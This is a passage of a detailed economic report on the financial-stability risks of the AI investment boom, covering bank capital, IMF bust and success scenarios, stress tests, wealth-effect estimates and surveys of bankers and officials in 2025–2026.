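| Room for policy | Fed rate of 5.25%; federal debt of 35% | Fed rate of 6.5%; federal debt of about 32% | Fed expected to raise rates; federal debt of about 100% |

The $3 trillion is mostly future rent and orders rather than loans, so it is not comparable with the $1.5 trillion of mortgages. But it is why the AI boom can be described as either a third the size of subprime or nearly as large, depending on what is counted.

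Bank capital is the clearest improvement since 2008. The ratio in the table divides a bank's common equity by its assets, after counting safe assets at less than their full value. A loss of $6 per $100 of these risk-weighted assets would bankrupt a bank with $5 of equity, but a bank with $13 would have $7 left. Lehman's 11% was based on a more generous definition of capital, which is one reason regulators now insist on common equity. Large banks must also keep enough cash and government bonds to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. The ECB says in its November review that euro area banks remain strongly placed to absorb shocks.

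But much of the AI debt is held outside the banks. Bank capital would probably prevent a repeat of what happened to Citigroup in 2008, though it would do little to protect a life insurer that held too many data-centre bonds.

### What is worse now

Both earlier busts came after a series of interest rate rises. The Fed raised its rate from 4.75% to 6.5% in 1999 and 2000, and from 1% to 5.25% between 2004 and 2006. Inflation was modest when each bust came, so the Fed could cut rates quickly. In late 2026 central banks are still raising rates because energy has pushed up prices, and long-term government bond yields have reached their highest level in two decades, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026). The ECB expects yields to rise further, which would cause losses for banks and funds that own the bonds.

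Governments also have much less room to borrow than they did in 2007. US federal debt was about 35% of national income that year, and rescues, stimulus and lost tax revenue raised it to about 70% by 2012. The same increase today would take it from about 100% to 135%. A one-point rise in interest rates, once it applied to the whole debt, would have cost the government 0.35% of national income a year in 2007 and would cost about 1% now. Siciliano, on the ECB's blog in August 2026, considers a fall in share prices most dangerous if it coincides with wider market instability that policymakers cannot easily calm, and finds "markedly less room to cut interest rates or use fiscal policy" than after the dot-com crash.

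This may be too gloomy if the trouble starts with AI. Eichengreen notes that borrowing for data centres has helped to push up American interest rates, so a collapse in that borrowing should bring them down. Weaker demand would also lower inflation, and a central bank has room to cut when rates are well above zero. The US government borrowed huge sums in 2020, when its debt was already around 80% of national income, and investors lent willingly. The worst case is a slump that begins with a jump in inflation or bond yields, because the Fed could not then cut rates without making that problem worse.

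Some of the rescue tools used in 2008 are also gone. Congress has since barred the Fed from making emergency loans to a single failing firm, as the Fed did with AIG, and barred the Treasury from guaranteeing money market funds as it did that year. The Fed can still lend to whole classes of borrowers with the Treasury's approval, as it did in 2020 and 2023, but using this power to help a group of insurers or credit funds would be slower and more awkward.

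The collateral also differs, because house prices can recover while chips keep losing value. American house prices returned to their old peak within about ten years, and a bank that had seized a house could rent it out while it waited. A house bought for $100 that loses 30% is worth $70, and may be worth $80 five years later. Chips that cost $100 and lose 35% a year are worth about $12 after five years, whatever happens to demand for AI. Steady repayment protects lenders against this, but a lender who agrees to wait for a recovery, as many mortgage lenders did after 2008, will usually lose more.

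The financing is also becoming riskier. Furman reports that capital spending by the five biggest AI spenders used about half of the cash their businesses generated in 2024 and 95% of it in the latest four quarters. New borrowing paid for about 9% of that spending in 2024 and about a third in the year to mid-2026. In January 2026 Aldasoro and colleagues judged the risks to financial stability moderate, but most of the debt in the Fed's count is newer than their assessment.

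### The IMF's proposed safeguards

Vamvakidis and Wu set out the IMF's priorities in October 2026. One is to put government debt on a sustainable path, which takes many years but would restore some of the missing room for policy. Another is to strengthen defences against cyberattacks, which the IMF treats as a separate risk to the financial system.

The proposal most directly relevant to AI would limit leverage in AI, private credit and other non-bank finance, as well as promises of cash that depend on assets nobody can sell quickly. The IMF proposes doing this partly through sector-specific capital requirements for banks and caps on their lending to these sectors. Capital rules can count only a fifth of a loan to a private credit fund as risky, so a bank with a 10% capital requirement may need just $200 million of capital for a $10 billion loan. A sector rule that counted the whole loan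 would require $1 billion, and the bank would charge more or lend less. If banks had needed full capital for their promises to SIVs and similar vehicles before 2007, they would probably have made far fewer of those promises.

Existing limits mostly apply to each borrower separately, so a bank can stay within its limit for every developer and still depend on the rent that one AI lab pays to all of them. A cap on concentration would address this gap, but for it to work, supervisors would need to know who the tenants are.

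Stricter rules for banks after 2008 probably helped private credit to grow, and stricter rules on lending to private credit could push more of it towards insurers, which bank supervisors do not oversee. Timing is also a problem, because higher capital requirements do the most good early in a boom, and companies had already sold most of 2026's record amount of AI debt by the time the IMF made its proposal. If supervisors imposed the requirements on existing loans during a sell-off, banks might refuse to renew credit to firms that could otherwise have survived. Applying them only to new loans would avoid that, but would not cover the debt of 2025 and 2026.

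The IMF also urges poorer countries to rebuild their reserves while they can still borrow on reasonable terms.

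## Scenarios and stress tests: estimated losses for banks, funds and economies

Americans have far more money in shares today than in 2000 or 2008, and the biggest companies are building data centres on a scale with no close precedent. The losses in those crashes therefore can't simply be scaled up to estimate the next one. Economists instead build scenarios, in which they choose an event and calculate what would follow from it. These are not forecasts, and the IMF doesn't estimate how likely its own scenario of an AI bust is.

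### How economists build a scenario

Economists measure a scenario's losses against a baseline, the path they expect the economy to take anyway. Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* that the IMF's October 2026 baseline has the world economy growing by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, and the American economy by 2.3% in both years. This baseline already assumes that the AI boom will moderate, so any loss in the scenario comes on top of a mild slowdown.

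The modeller then chooses a shock, such as a 20% fall in American share prices, and uses a model, a set of equations fitted to past data, to estimate the consequences. Households that have lost money buy less, companies that can't raise money cheaply build less, lenders charge more, and foreign suppliers lose orders.

Finally, she has to assume a response from governments and central banks, which can matter as much as the shock. Suppose the shock alone would lower output by 2%. A common rule of thumb is that cutting interest rates by one percentage point raises output by about half a percent after a year or two. If the central bank cuts by two points, the loss shrinks to about 1%. If inflation prevents it from cutting, the loss stays at 2%.

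Results can also be hard to compare because some describe the level of output and others describe its growth. If output is 1% below the baseline in 2028, growth may have been one percentage point lower in a single year or half a percentage point lower in each of two years.

### The wealth effect in dollars

If Americans lose $10 trillion on their shares and spend 3 cents less a year for each dollar lost, their yearly spending falls by $300 billion, or about 1% of a $32 trillion economy.

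The S&P 500 is worth about $65 trillion, so a 20% fall would erase $13 trillion. Foreign investors would bear roughly a quarter of that, leaving US investors with a loss of about $10 trillion.

The 3 cents is close to an estimate by Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (2021). They compared American counties whose residents owned a lot of shares with counties whose residents owned few. When the stock market rose, the counties with more share wealth gained more jobs and pay in businesses that serve local customers, such as shops and restaurants, but not in factories that sell to the whole country. This suggests that local spending caused the gains, because a general improvement in the economy would have helped the factories too. From the size of the difference, the economists calculated that people spend 3.2 cents more a year for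 each extra dollar of share wealth. They also estimated that a 20% rise in share prices raises the country's total pay by at least 1.7% within two years if the central bank does nothing to offset it.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much the autumn 2026 sell-off could have reduced spending. Between 6 October and 20 November the S&P 500 lost about $8 trillion, of which Americans bore about $6 trillion. If prices had stayed at that level for a year, their spending would have fallen by $180 billion, or 0.6% of national income. By 4 December prices had recovered enough to cut the estimated fall in spending to roughly $100 billion.

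All these figures could be far off. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares, and rich people usually change their spending by less for each dollar gained or lost. Some owners may never have spent more when AI-linked stocks soared, so they would have little to cut back. On the other hand, the data behind the 3.2 cents end in 2015, and share wealth has grown a great deal since. The BIS's *Progress and peril*, a chapter of its 2026 annual report, notes that the value of shares relative to income has more than doubled since 2010, so a 20% fall now takes away more than twice as much relative to income as it did then.

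The IMF thinks households are unlikely to start a systemic crisis, because their debts have fallen in recent years and their net worth has risen, as 后 (2026) reports in *IMF：全球金融稳定面临三大风险，主权债收益率急剧上升*. But it expects a fall in share or house prices to reduce spending and to hurt poorer households disproportionately. Poorer households own few shares, but many of them work in the shops and restaurants where the rich would spend less.

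### The IMF's scenario of an AI bust

In the IMF's bust scenario of October 2026, AI doesn't raise productivity as planned, and investors lower their profit expectations for technology companies. American shares fall 20% and credit becomes much harder to get. By 2028 world GDP is 1.1% below the baseline. The loss is 1.8% in the United States and 1.7% in Asia, according to 葛's *专访IMF研究部世界经济主管* (2026), an interview with Deniz Igan of the IMF's research department.

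A 1.8% loss of US output need not mean a recession. If baseline growth is 2.3% in both 2027 and 2028, the economy would grow by about 1.4% a year in the scenario. Even if the whole loss came in one year, the economy would grow by 0.5% that year. People would lose jobs, but output would not fall as it did after 2008, when it dropped by about 4%.

A simple calculation roughly reproduces the American figure from the IMF's much more elaborate model. The wealth effect of a 20% fall is a little under 1% of GDP. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, or 3.6% of GDP a year on average, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026). If a bust cut that spending by a third, and half of the cut fell on imported equipment, American output would fall by another 0.6%. The total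 is about 1.5%, and higher borrowing costs for everyone else could easily account for the rest.

Asia loses nearly as much as the United States because it makes the hardware. The Asian average includes countries that sell few chips, so Taiwan and South Korea would presumably lose much more. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网. Just returning to that earlier level would mean a fall of about 44%.

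The IMF also expects the dollar to weaken in this scenario, as it did in 2002 but not in 2008.

Two other sets of figures from the same week differ from the 1.1%. In the first, *IMF答一财：AI概念股若遭抛售恐殃及实体经济，宏观政策“救市”空间严重受限* (葛, 2026) reports that an unwinding of AI investment would lower world GDP by up to 0.4%, investment by up to 1.3% and consumption by up to 0.6% by 2028. This is probably a narrower shock, without the full 20% fall and the credit squeeze. Investment is about a quarter of world output and household spending a little over half, so the two falls together should lower GDP by about 0.7%, more than the 0.4% reported. Presumably investment and consumption hit their low points in different years, or governments offset part of the fall.

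The other is 凤凰网's figure, taken from The Wall Street Journal, which is a reduction of up to 1.3 percentage points in world growth in 2028. It could be consistent with the 1.1% figure. If the boom continued for a while and left output 0.2% above the baseline in 2027, a fall to 1.1% below the baseline in 2028 would lower that year's growth by 1.3 points. The 1.1% figure is safer to quote because the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) presents its scenarios as effects on the level of GDP.

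A year earlier, in October 2025, the IMF estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices combined with tighter credit would reduce global growth by 0.4% relative to the baseline, according to its *global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026). The estimate has since nearly tripled, partly because AI has become a larger part of the economy and partly, it seems, because the IMF chose a harsher shock.

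### Core firms and the rest

The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report*, published the same week, separates "core" AI firms from the others. The core firms have reportedly made good profits so far, which has eased the pressure on their valuations. In *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns*, Tom's Hardware guesses that the core consists of firms such as Nvidia, AMD, TSMC and the memory makers, which have sold most of their output years in advance. In theory, if a firm outside the core failed, only its own investors would suffer.

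The weakness of this argument is that the core firms' advance sales include sales to the others, partly through circular deals. According to *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026), Jason Wu of the IMF calls the danger in such deals a "triple whammy". He presumably means the lower revenue forecasts, lower valuations and weaker debt that he and Vamvakidis list elsewhere.

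The IMF is less worried that the first fall would drag down other companies' shares directly. Athanasios Vamvakidis, a deputy director at the IMF, told reporters in Bangkok that investors had distinguished well between sectors in 2026, since shares outside AI had done neither very well nor very badly as a group. 葛 reports that he expects the damage to come in a second round. Lower wealth and investment would weaken the economy, which would then pull down other shares and widen credit spreads. Central banks would keep fighting inflation unless the shock pushed prices down.

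To judge which foreign stock markets would fall furthest, the IMF uses beta, the percentage by which a market usually moves when AI shares move by 1%. Asia's advanced markets have high betas, while the euro area, Britain and most emerging markets have low ones. Most of these betas fell during 2026. Investors in a low-beta market such as Britain could still lose money if they own Nvidia through a fund.

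### Scenarios in which AI succeeds

The IMF also modelled two optimistic scenarios. In the better one, AI spreads quickly and raises global productivity by 0.8% over ten years, with two-thirds of the gain in the first five. World GDP is 0.6% above the baseline in 2029 and eventually nearly 1% above it.

In the other scenario, AI works but Asian factories can't make enough hardware. Prices of high-tech goods jump, and the productivity gains come late. World GDP is only 0.2% higher by 2029, American inflation is 0.4 percentage points higher by 2028, and the Federal Reserve has to raise its interest rate by about 0.7 percentage points.

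This shortage scenario could also hurt shareholders. In the earlier share-price formula, with a discount rate of 8% and profit growth of 5%, a permanent rise in the discount rate to 8.7% lowers the multiple from 33 to 27, a fall of about 19%. That is almost as large as the fall in the bust scenario, even though AI succeeds in this one. If investors see the shortage as temporary and expect the higher rate to last only three years, the price falls by just 2%.

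### Gita Gopinath's estimate of wealth losses

Gita Gopinath, a Harvard economist and the IMF's second most senior official until August 2025, published a much larger estimate in The Economist in October 2025. She estimated that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust would cost American households more than $20 trillion, about 70% of a year's national income, and foreign investors more than $15 trillion, about 20% of the rest of the world's yearly income. Foreigners lost around $2 trillion in the dot-com crash itself. She estimated that American consumption growth would drop by 3.5 percentage points and overall growth by 2 percentage points, before counting any fall in investment.

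Her figures imply a wealth effect of about 3.7 cents per dollar. American consumers spend about $21 trillion a year, and 3.5% of that is about $735 billion, which I divided by the $20 trillion.

The foreign loss is harder to reproduce. Foreigners owned $19.86 trillion of American shares in June 2025, and a 49% fall, like the S&P 500's in the dot-com crash, would cost them $9.7 trillion. To reach $15 trillion, she must have assumed a steeper fall or counted other assets, perhaps stakes of 10% or more in American companies, which the Treasury's survey leaves out.

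Her estimate is now too low. On 4 December 2026, even after the sell-off, the S&P 500 was about 9% above its level when she published, so the same percentage fall would cost American households about $22 trillion. Foreigners now own perhaps $23 trillion of American shares, and a 49% fall would cost them over $11 trillion on those alone. But a fall on the scale she described hasn't happened. The loss in the autumn of 2026 was about $8 trillion at its worst, less than a quarter of the combined $35 trillion she estimated, and shares have since regained much of it.

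In the IMF's milder scenario, foreigners would lose about $4.6 trillion on their American shares, plus any loss on the dollar. A European pension fund with 40% of its money in world shares has about a quarter of its assets in American companies. If American shares fell 20% and the dollar held steady, the fund would lose about 5% of its assets. If the dollar also fell 10%, it would lose about 7%. In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026), Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, describes a severe case in which a correction could cascade through the indebted, circular AI industry. She warns that because foreigners own so much of the industry, "the losses could spread around the world".

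### Stress tests of banks

A stress test estimates what a bad scenario would do to banks. It starts with each bank's capital, subtracts the losses the scenario would cause on its loans and securities, adds the profits it would still earn, and compares the result with the regulatory limit. If a bank has capital equal to 12% of its risk-weighted assets and loses 4 percentage points after profits, it ends at 8% and passes if the limit is 7%. A bank that started at 10.5% and lost the same amount would end at 6.5% and fail, though it would still be solvent.

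In the IMF's October 2026 test, banks with 22% of the world's bank assets would end below their limits, up from 18% a year earlier, Vamvakidis and Wu report. The 22% counts all the assets of those banks and does not measure how much they would lose. The IMF concludes that the system as a whole would hold up.

This exercise is separate from the bust scenario, but its adverse case also includes an AI-led market correction, along with an energy shock, higher inflation and higher bond yields. We therefore can't tell how many of the weak banks would fail because of AI. Combining these shocks is reasonable, however, because bonds no longer protect investors as reliably when shares fall. In April 2026 the IMF warned that frequent supply shocks had eroded this protection, and that investors might have to sell shares and bonds at the same time.

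American banks' loans to non-bank financial firms rose 18% in 2026, and their exposure to private equity and private credit rose 30%, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *IMF report details a financial system with rising risks and vulnerabilities* (2026). The site is hostile to the IMF, but the figures come from the IMF's report. The IMF doesn't think these exposures are a systemic risk on their own, but says they could cause significant losses under severe stress.

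National tests don't isolate AI either, although some assume a crash much deeper than the IMF's. The Federal Reserve's June 2025 test assumed that American share prices halved, house prices fell by a third and unemployment reached 10%. The 22 banks tested lost about $550 billion in this scenario. After counting profits, their common equity fell from 13.4% to 11.6% of risk-weighted assets.

Most of the $550 billion in losses came from credit cards, business loans and property. A harsher test adds the $250 billion that large American banks would lose if a quarter of their exposure to AI-related companies went bad. With roughly $10 trillion of risk-weighted assets, their capital ratio would fall another 2.5 points to about 9%, twice the basic minimum of 4.5%. Some of the $250 billion is probably already counted in the $550 billion, so this overstates the damage. But a bank that lent far too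 much to one developer could do worse than the average.

In the Bank of England's December 2025 stress test, which assumed a deep recession with interest rates at 8%, the common equity of Britain's largest lenders fell from 14.5% to 11% of risk-weighted assets. That month the Bank also started an exercise on private equity and private credit, in which banks and funds describe what they would do in a severe downturn, including what they would sell. This exercise is more relevant to the risk from AI than an ordinary bank test, because such funds hold much of the data-centre debt. The Bank planned to publish the final results in early 2027.

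### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Assumed shock | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2025 | Moderate fall in AI shares, tighter credit | World growth 0.4% lower |
| Gopinath, October 2025 | Crash on the scale of the dot-com bust | Over $20 trillion for American households and over $15 trillion for foreigners; American growth 2 points lower |
| IMF, October 2026, AI bust | American shares fall 20%, much tighter credit | GDP in 2028 lower by 1.1% worldwide, 1.8% in the US and 1.7% in Asia |
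| IMF, October 2026, AI investment unwinds | Withdrawal of AI investment | By 2028, world GDP down by up to 0.4%, investment by 1.3%, consumption by 0.6% |
| IMF bank test, October 2026 | Energy, inflation and bond-yield shocks with an AI correction | Banks with 22% of world bank assets below capital limits |
| Federal Reserve bank test, June 2025 | Severe recession, share prices halve | About $550 billion; capital ratio falls from 13.4% to 11.6% |
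| Bank of England bank test, December 2025 | Deep recession, interest rates at 8% | Capital ratio falls from 14.5% to 11% |

American households lose about twice as much in Gopinath's crash scenario as in the IMF's, yet both scenarios lower American output by about 2%. This is because she counts only the effect of lower consumption, while the IMF also counts investment, trade and the price of credit. Running her scenario through the IMF's model would give a much larger loss of output. Her figure is also a change in growth, while the IMF's is the gap from the baseline in 2028.

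The bank tests look much calmer than the wealth figures because losses on shares fall first on their owners rather than on lenders.

Scenarios from rating agencies and consultants are less useful because these firms seldom publish enough of their models for others to check. Moody's scenario of a 40% fall in AI valuations is an example. If only the six large AI-linked companies fell that much, the American market would lose a little under 12%, about what the S&P 500 lost in the autumn of 2026. For the market to fall by the IMF's 20%, the other companies would also have to fall by about 12%. The total loss therefore depends on how far the fall spreads, which scenarios usually assume at the start.

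### What the models leave out

Large economic models usually take the credit squeeze as an input. The economist chooses how far credit spreads rise, and the model calculates the effect on spending, so the estimate includes a run only if the economist assumes one. In the autumn of 2026 the fall in American shares was more than half the size of the one in the IMF's scenario, but spreads for investment-grade companies rose by only 0.11 percentage points. The IMF's estimated loss would be too large if that pattern held, but much too small if a run on credit funds closed the market for new loans.

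Runs could happen in places that few stress tests cover. Vamvakidis and Wu point out that direct-lending funds have promised their borrowers money on demand. In a squeeze, borrowers would ask for that money just as the funds' investors wanted to withdraw theirs. They also note that pension funds and insurers increasingly rely on the same asset managers, so many of them might sell at once.

Bank stress tests tend to stop at the capital ratio and leave out how banks respond to it. A bank that ends at 6.5%, below a 7% minimum, could get back to the minimum by shrinking its risk-weighted assets by about 7%, which means making fewer loans. If banks with 22% of the world's bank assets all did this, lending worldwide would shrink by about 1.6%, and most of the borrowers affected would have no connection to AI. The banks' customers might then default, causing losses that the test didn't count.

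Circular defaults are missing for a similar reason. A typical model gives each industry its own default rate, which rises when the economy weakens. It doesn't account for one AI lab paying the rent on several data centres, or a chipmaker guaranteeing its customers' loans.

AI's effect on productivity is the hardest omission to judge. The IMF's bust begins with AI failing to make workers more productive, but AI-linked stocks could also crash while the technology does very well. If competition halved the price of AI models, the labs would earn less and their shares would fall, but hospitals, banks and software firms would get the same work done for less. Output would fall as poorer shareholders spent less, and rise as AI got cheaper. In the IMF's scenarios, the gain would be 0.6% of world GDP by 2029. The loss and the gain can't simply be added together, since they come from separate runs of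 the model. But they suggest that a crash would do less lasting harm if it came from falling AI prices than if it came from AI failing to raise productivity.

AI could raise output by more than the scenarios assume. Georgieva writes that it could add about half a point a year to world growth over the next decade, leaving output about 5% higher. The IMF's best scenario adds about 1%, though this is on top of any gains already in the baseline. The World Bank (2026) notes that estimates of AI's effect generally span about ten years. Loans secured by chips usually last about five, so a borrower could go bankrupt well before the gains needed to repay the loan arrive.

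## Surveys and official judgements of the risk

Economic models can't estimate how likely an AI bust is, so newspapers often cite surveys of bankers and investors. Twice a year, staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York ask about two dozen people at securities dealers, banks, investment funds and advisory firms what could threaten American financial stability. Of the 23 people they asked in September and October 2026, 87% named AI, as Lichtenberg reports, up from 50% in the survey published in May. A broad fall in risky assets came second, at 52%. Higher long-term interest rates got 48%, and cyberattacks and the sustainability of government debt got 43% each, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞's report *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險* (2026).

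Twenty of the New York Fed's 23 contacts (87%) expressed concern, up from ten of 20 in the spring. If both groups had been drawn at random from the same large population, a gap that wide would occur by chance less than one time in fifty, so concern very probably grew. But the New York Fed doesn't choose its contacts at random, and they read much the same news.

Respondents also meant different things by "AI". Some worried about AI-driven cyberattacks, some about complicated financing, and some that slower profit growth would set off a general fall in share prices. The 87% includes anyone who worried only about cyberattacks.

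The percentage measures how many people named a risk, not its probability. Suppose 20 of the 23 each think an AI crash has a 10% chance of happening, while the other three think an oil shock has a 60% chance. AI would score 87% and oil 13%, even though the three people's estimate for oil is six times as high as the others' estimate for AI. The percentage doesn't measure damage either. 樊 reports that the respondents expected the worst consequences from cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt.

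### Two other surveys

The Bank of England surveys more people and asks more precise questions. Executives in charge of risk management or treasury generally fill in the form (Bank of England, *Systemic Risk Survey Results*, 2026). The questionnaire for late 2025 asks about risks that could cause a significant loss of confidence in the British financial system (Bank of England 2025). In the first survey of 2026, 57 firms, two-thirds of those asked, replied between 19 January and 16 February (Regulation Tomorrow, *BoE Systemic Risk Survey results H1 2026*, 2026).

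Geopolitical risk and cyberattacks were still the most common answers. More firms than before named AI, and more called it the hardest risk to manage or the most likely to materialise, according to the law firm CMS's *BoE* (2026). Yet the firms' confidence in the system was about the same as six months earlier, as was the probability they gave to a high-impact event in the near future. AI may have displaced other worries, and some firms may have been thinking of faulty AI in their own offices. The firms answered before most of the year's AI borrowing and before the autumn sell-off.

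Bank of America's monthly survey asks fund managers to pick the biggest "tail risk", meaning an unlikely event that would do great damage. In November 2025, 45% of about 170 managers chose an AI bubble, more than chose any other risk, and 53% said AI-linked stocks were already in a bubble. The managers held only 3.7% of their money in cash, which Bank of America treats as a signal to sell because it means investors are already fully invested. Many of them therefore stayed invested even though they thought prices were too high. This can be reasonable, because a manager whose clients compare her with an index every quarter may lose them if she sells a year too early.

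### How earlier surveys did

In the autumn of 2024, the New York Fed's 24 contacts ranked American government debt as the top risk, with trade tied for fifth with inflation, according to investingLive's *The Fed's twice yearly Financial Stability Report highlights*. The following April, President Trump's new tariffs sent the S&P 500 down about 12% in four trading days. Trade had been a top concern in 2019, but the next shock was a pandemic. In late 2022, the most common answers were inflation and rising interest rates. Those answers were more accurate, since rising rates helped bring down Silicon Valley Bank the following March, though few people had foreseen a run by depositors.

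The survey gave better warning about AI. In the spring of 2025, 9% of contacts named it as a possible shock in the next 12 to 18 months, Longport (2025) reports. By the autumn the share was 30%, according to WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025), and the sell-off began about a year later.

| Survey | Contacts | Named AI | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 22 | 2 (9%) | Global trade |
| Autumn 2025 | 23 | 7 (30%) | Policy uncertainty |
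| Spring 2026 | 20 | 10 (50%) | Geopolitical risk |
| Autumn 2026 | 23 | 20 (87%) | AI |

The risk that respondents name most often is usually one that has been in the news. Global trade ranked first in the spring of the tariffs, and AI ranked first once its borrowing was regularly reported. A risk that few people name can still happen, and a high score mostly means that people are already watching that risk. Furman would find the 87% reassuring, since he thinks crises start in assets that people believe to be safe.

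### What the official bodies concluded

Central banks publish reasons as well as rankings, and their reasons differ more than their headlines do.

The Bank of England gave its assessment on 26 November 2026, after the worst of the sell-off. It found that some weaknesses had amplified price moves within markets, but that little had spread from one market to another and that the British financial system had coped. It is more worried about the future. Finance for AI is growing very fast, in forms that are complex, circular and opaque, and the Bank thinks this makes it "increasingly likely" that stress in one area will reach another. In July it had already noted a substantial increase in the use of borrowed money in stock markets. Share prices still looked too high on some measures even after the autumn's falls, 信報財經新聞 reports. The Bank based its finding of limited damage on what markets did,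 but its warning is an inference from how they are connected, and the autumn's sell-off tested those connections only lightly.

Two weeks earlier, the Federal Reserve judged household and business debt and the risk of runs to be moderate, but saw more reason to watch leverage at hedge funds and life insurers. It thinks the build-out could soon outgrow the telecom boom of the 1990s. According to 信報財經新聞, the Fed says large companies that guarantee small ones through circular financing could absorb losses in a downturn and protect everybody else, or could have far more at risk than their balance sheets show. The same guarantee can do both, and which effect matters more depends on whether losses stay small compared with the guarantor's cash. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, said on 16 November that its staff had begun to model a range of outcomes, from a growth boom to an AI disappointment.

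Zhang Tao gave the BIS's warning about the speed of a correction in June. *How AI boom exposes investors to risk* (Wu, 2026), a South China Morning Post article, also reports his concerns that lighter oversight of non-bank lenders can leave blind spots and that several weaknesses in the financial system could act together.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 group of large economies, has given a narrower warning. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers in October 2025 that asset prices might be out of line with the uncertain outlook, leaving markets open to a disorderly fall. Bailey is also governor of the Bank of England, so this warning and the Bank's are hardly independent.

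### Why a correction may come even if prices are fair

Five ECB economists make the boldest forecast that could be mistaken for an official one. Writing in a personal capacity on the ECB's blog, Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI boom* that a correction is likely whether or not investors are being rational.

Part of the argument comes from *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), by Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi. Uncertainty about growth makes a share worth more, because faster growth raises its value by more than equally slower growth lowers it. In the earlier formula, a share is worth 1/(r − g) times next year's profit. With a discount rate of 8% and certain growth of 4%, that is 25 times profit. If growth is equally likely to be 2% or 6%, the share is worth the average of about 17 and 50 times profit, which is about 33.

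At first, investors can protect themselves by owning many other assets, because a failed experiment at one company doesn't hurt the others. As the technology spreads, the whole economy comes to depend on it, so investors can no longer diversify away the risk and they demand a higher return. If growth does turn out to be 6% but the discount rate has risen to 9.5%, the multiple is about 29. The share price has then fallen even though AI has succeeded, unless profits have meanwhile grown by about a sixth or more.

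The other part of the argument is simpler. Overconfident buyers push prices too high, and prices drop when the confidence fades.

Andersson and colleagues admit that nobody can know the date, and that prices could go much higher first and stay higher after a correction. This makes the forecast hard to prove wrong. American shares did fall by more than 10% within about three months of the post, but falls of that size happen every couple of years or so. The historical examples (railways, electricity and radio, the internet) all ended in a bust. In *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You included booms that did not. They found 40 episodes since the 1920s in which the shares of an American industry at least doubled within two years. In 21 of them, prices fell by 40% or more within the next two years. So a crash is common after a boom like Nvidia's, but far from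 certain.

According to the post, euro area households own about €440 billion of American technology shares through funds, often without realising how concentrated their holdings are. Withdrawals could force those funds into fire sales. European stock markets consist largely of companies in older industries and look less likely to crash on their own, but they have usually fallen when American markets fell.

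### Those who expect a fall without a crisis

David Solomon, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, said in November 2025 that share prices would probably drop 10% to 20% at some point in the following 12 to 24 months. He considered this normal and said the bank's usual advice was to stay invested. Both the forecast and the advice have been right so far. The S&P 500 fell 11.6% in the autumn of 2026, but its low of about 6,900 on 20 November was still slightly above its level when he spoke. Anyone who sold because of his forecast would have missed a year of gains and could not have bought back at a lower price.

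Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan gave a probability, which is rare. He told the BBC in October 2025 that if markets were pricing in a 10% chance of a serious fall, he would put it nearer 30%. He was thinking of geopolitics and government spending as well as AI. He expected AI to pay off overall, even if many of its investors did badly.

Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called AI an "industrial bubble" that same month. He meant that investors were funding good and bad ideas alike, and that society would keep the useful inventions after the losing companies went bankrupt, whereas a banking bubble leaves nothing behind.

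Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, gave the clearest reason for expecting no crisis. He argued in October 2025 that companies weren't paying for the AI boom with debt, so a correction would hurt shareholders without necessarily reaching the rest of the financial system. Soon afterwards, Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, warned that heavier borrowing by AI companies could mean bigger losses if investors lost their enthusiasm, as Treasury Today reported. Companies have since sold AI debt at a record pace, which undermines Gourinchas's premise. Furman's version of the argument holds up better because it depends on the lenders having borrowed little themselves, even if the AI debt is large. As far as anyone can see, that is true of most private credit funds.

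Eichengreen, Barr and Furman agree that losses on shares alone need not cause a financial crisis. Unlike Furman, Eichengreen and Barr doubt that the published figures on funds and insurers give a fair picture of who holds the riskier loans and with how much borrowed money. Better data could settle much of this disagreement.

### Those who think prices are justified

In October 2025, Peter Oppenheimer, a strategist at Goldman Sachs, argued that technology shares were not yet in a bubble. He said that profits had driven most of their rise, that the leading firms had unusually strong balance sheets, and that a few established companies dominated AI, whereas past bubbles had drawn in many new entrants.

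The first reason has held up, since expected profits rose faster than share prices over the following year. The second is weaker now that the companies spending the most on AI use nearly all their operating cash for investment. The third has looked weaker since Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the public.

In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006), Pástor and Veronesi argued that investors' uncertainty about future profits was great enough to justify even the prices of that period. If so, the crash that followed, in which some savers lost three-quarters of their money, doesn't prove that buyers in 1999 had been irrational. Prices can be fair and still be likely to fall a lot.

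Unlike the sceptics, the defenders expect businesses outside the AI industry to pay enough, soon enough, to cover the cost of the data centres. Sceptics think too much of today's revenue comes from other AI companies and their investors. Neither side can prove its case from past results, because Anthropic's offer price alone depended on growth of about 44% a year for five years.

### Whose interests are involved

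Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan earn fees when companies sell shares and bonds. Bezos owns a large part of Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic. Burry had already bet against Nvidia when he said that its chips wouldn't last. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to claims that others can check, such as those about profits and cash flow. The New York Fed's contacts also work for firms with money at stake, though they gain little by slanting their answers, which are anonymous.

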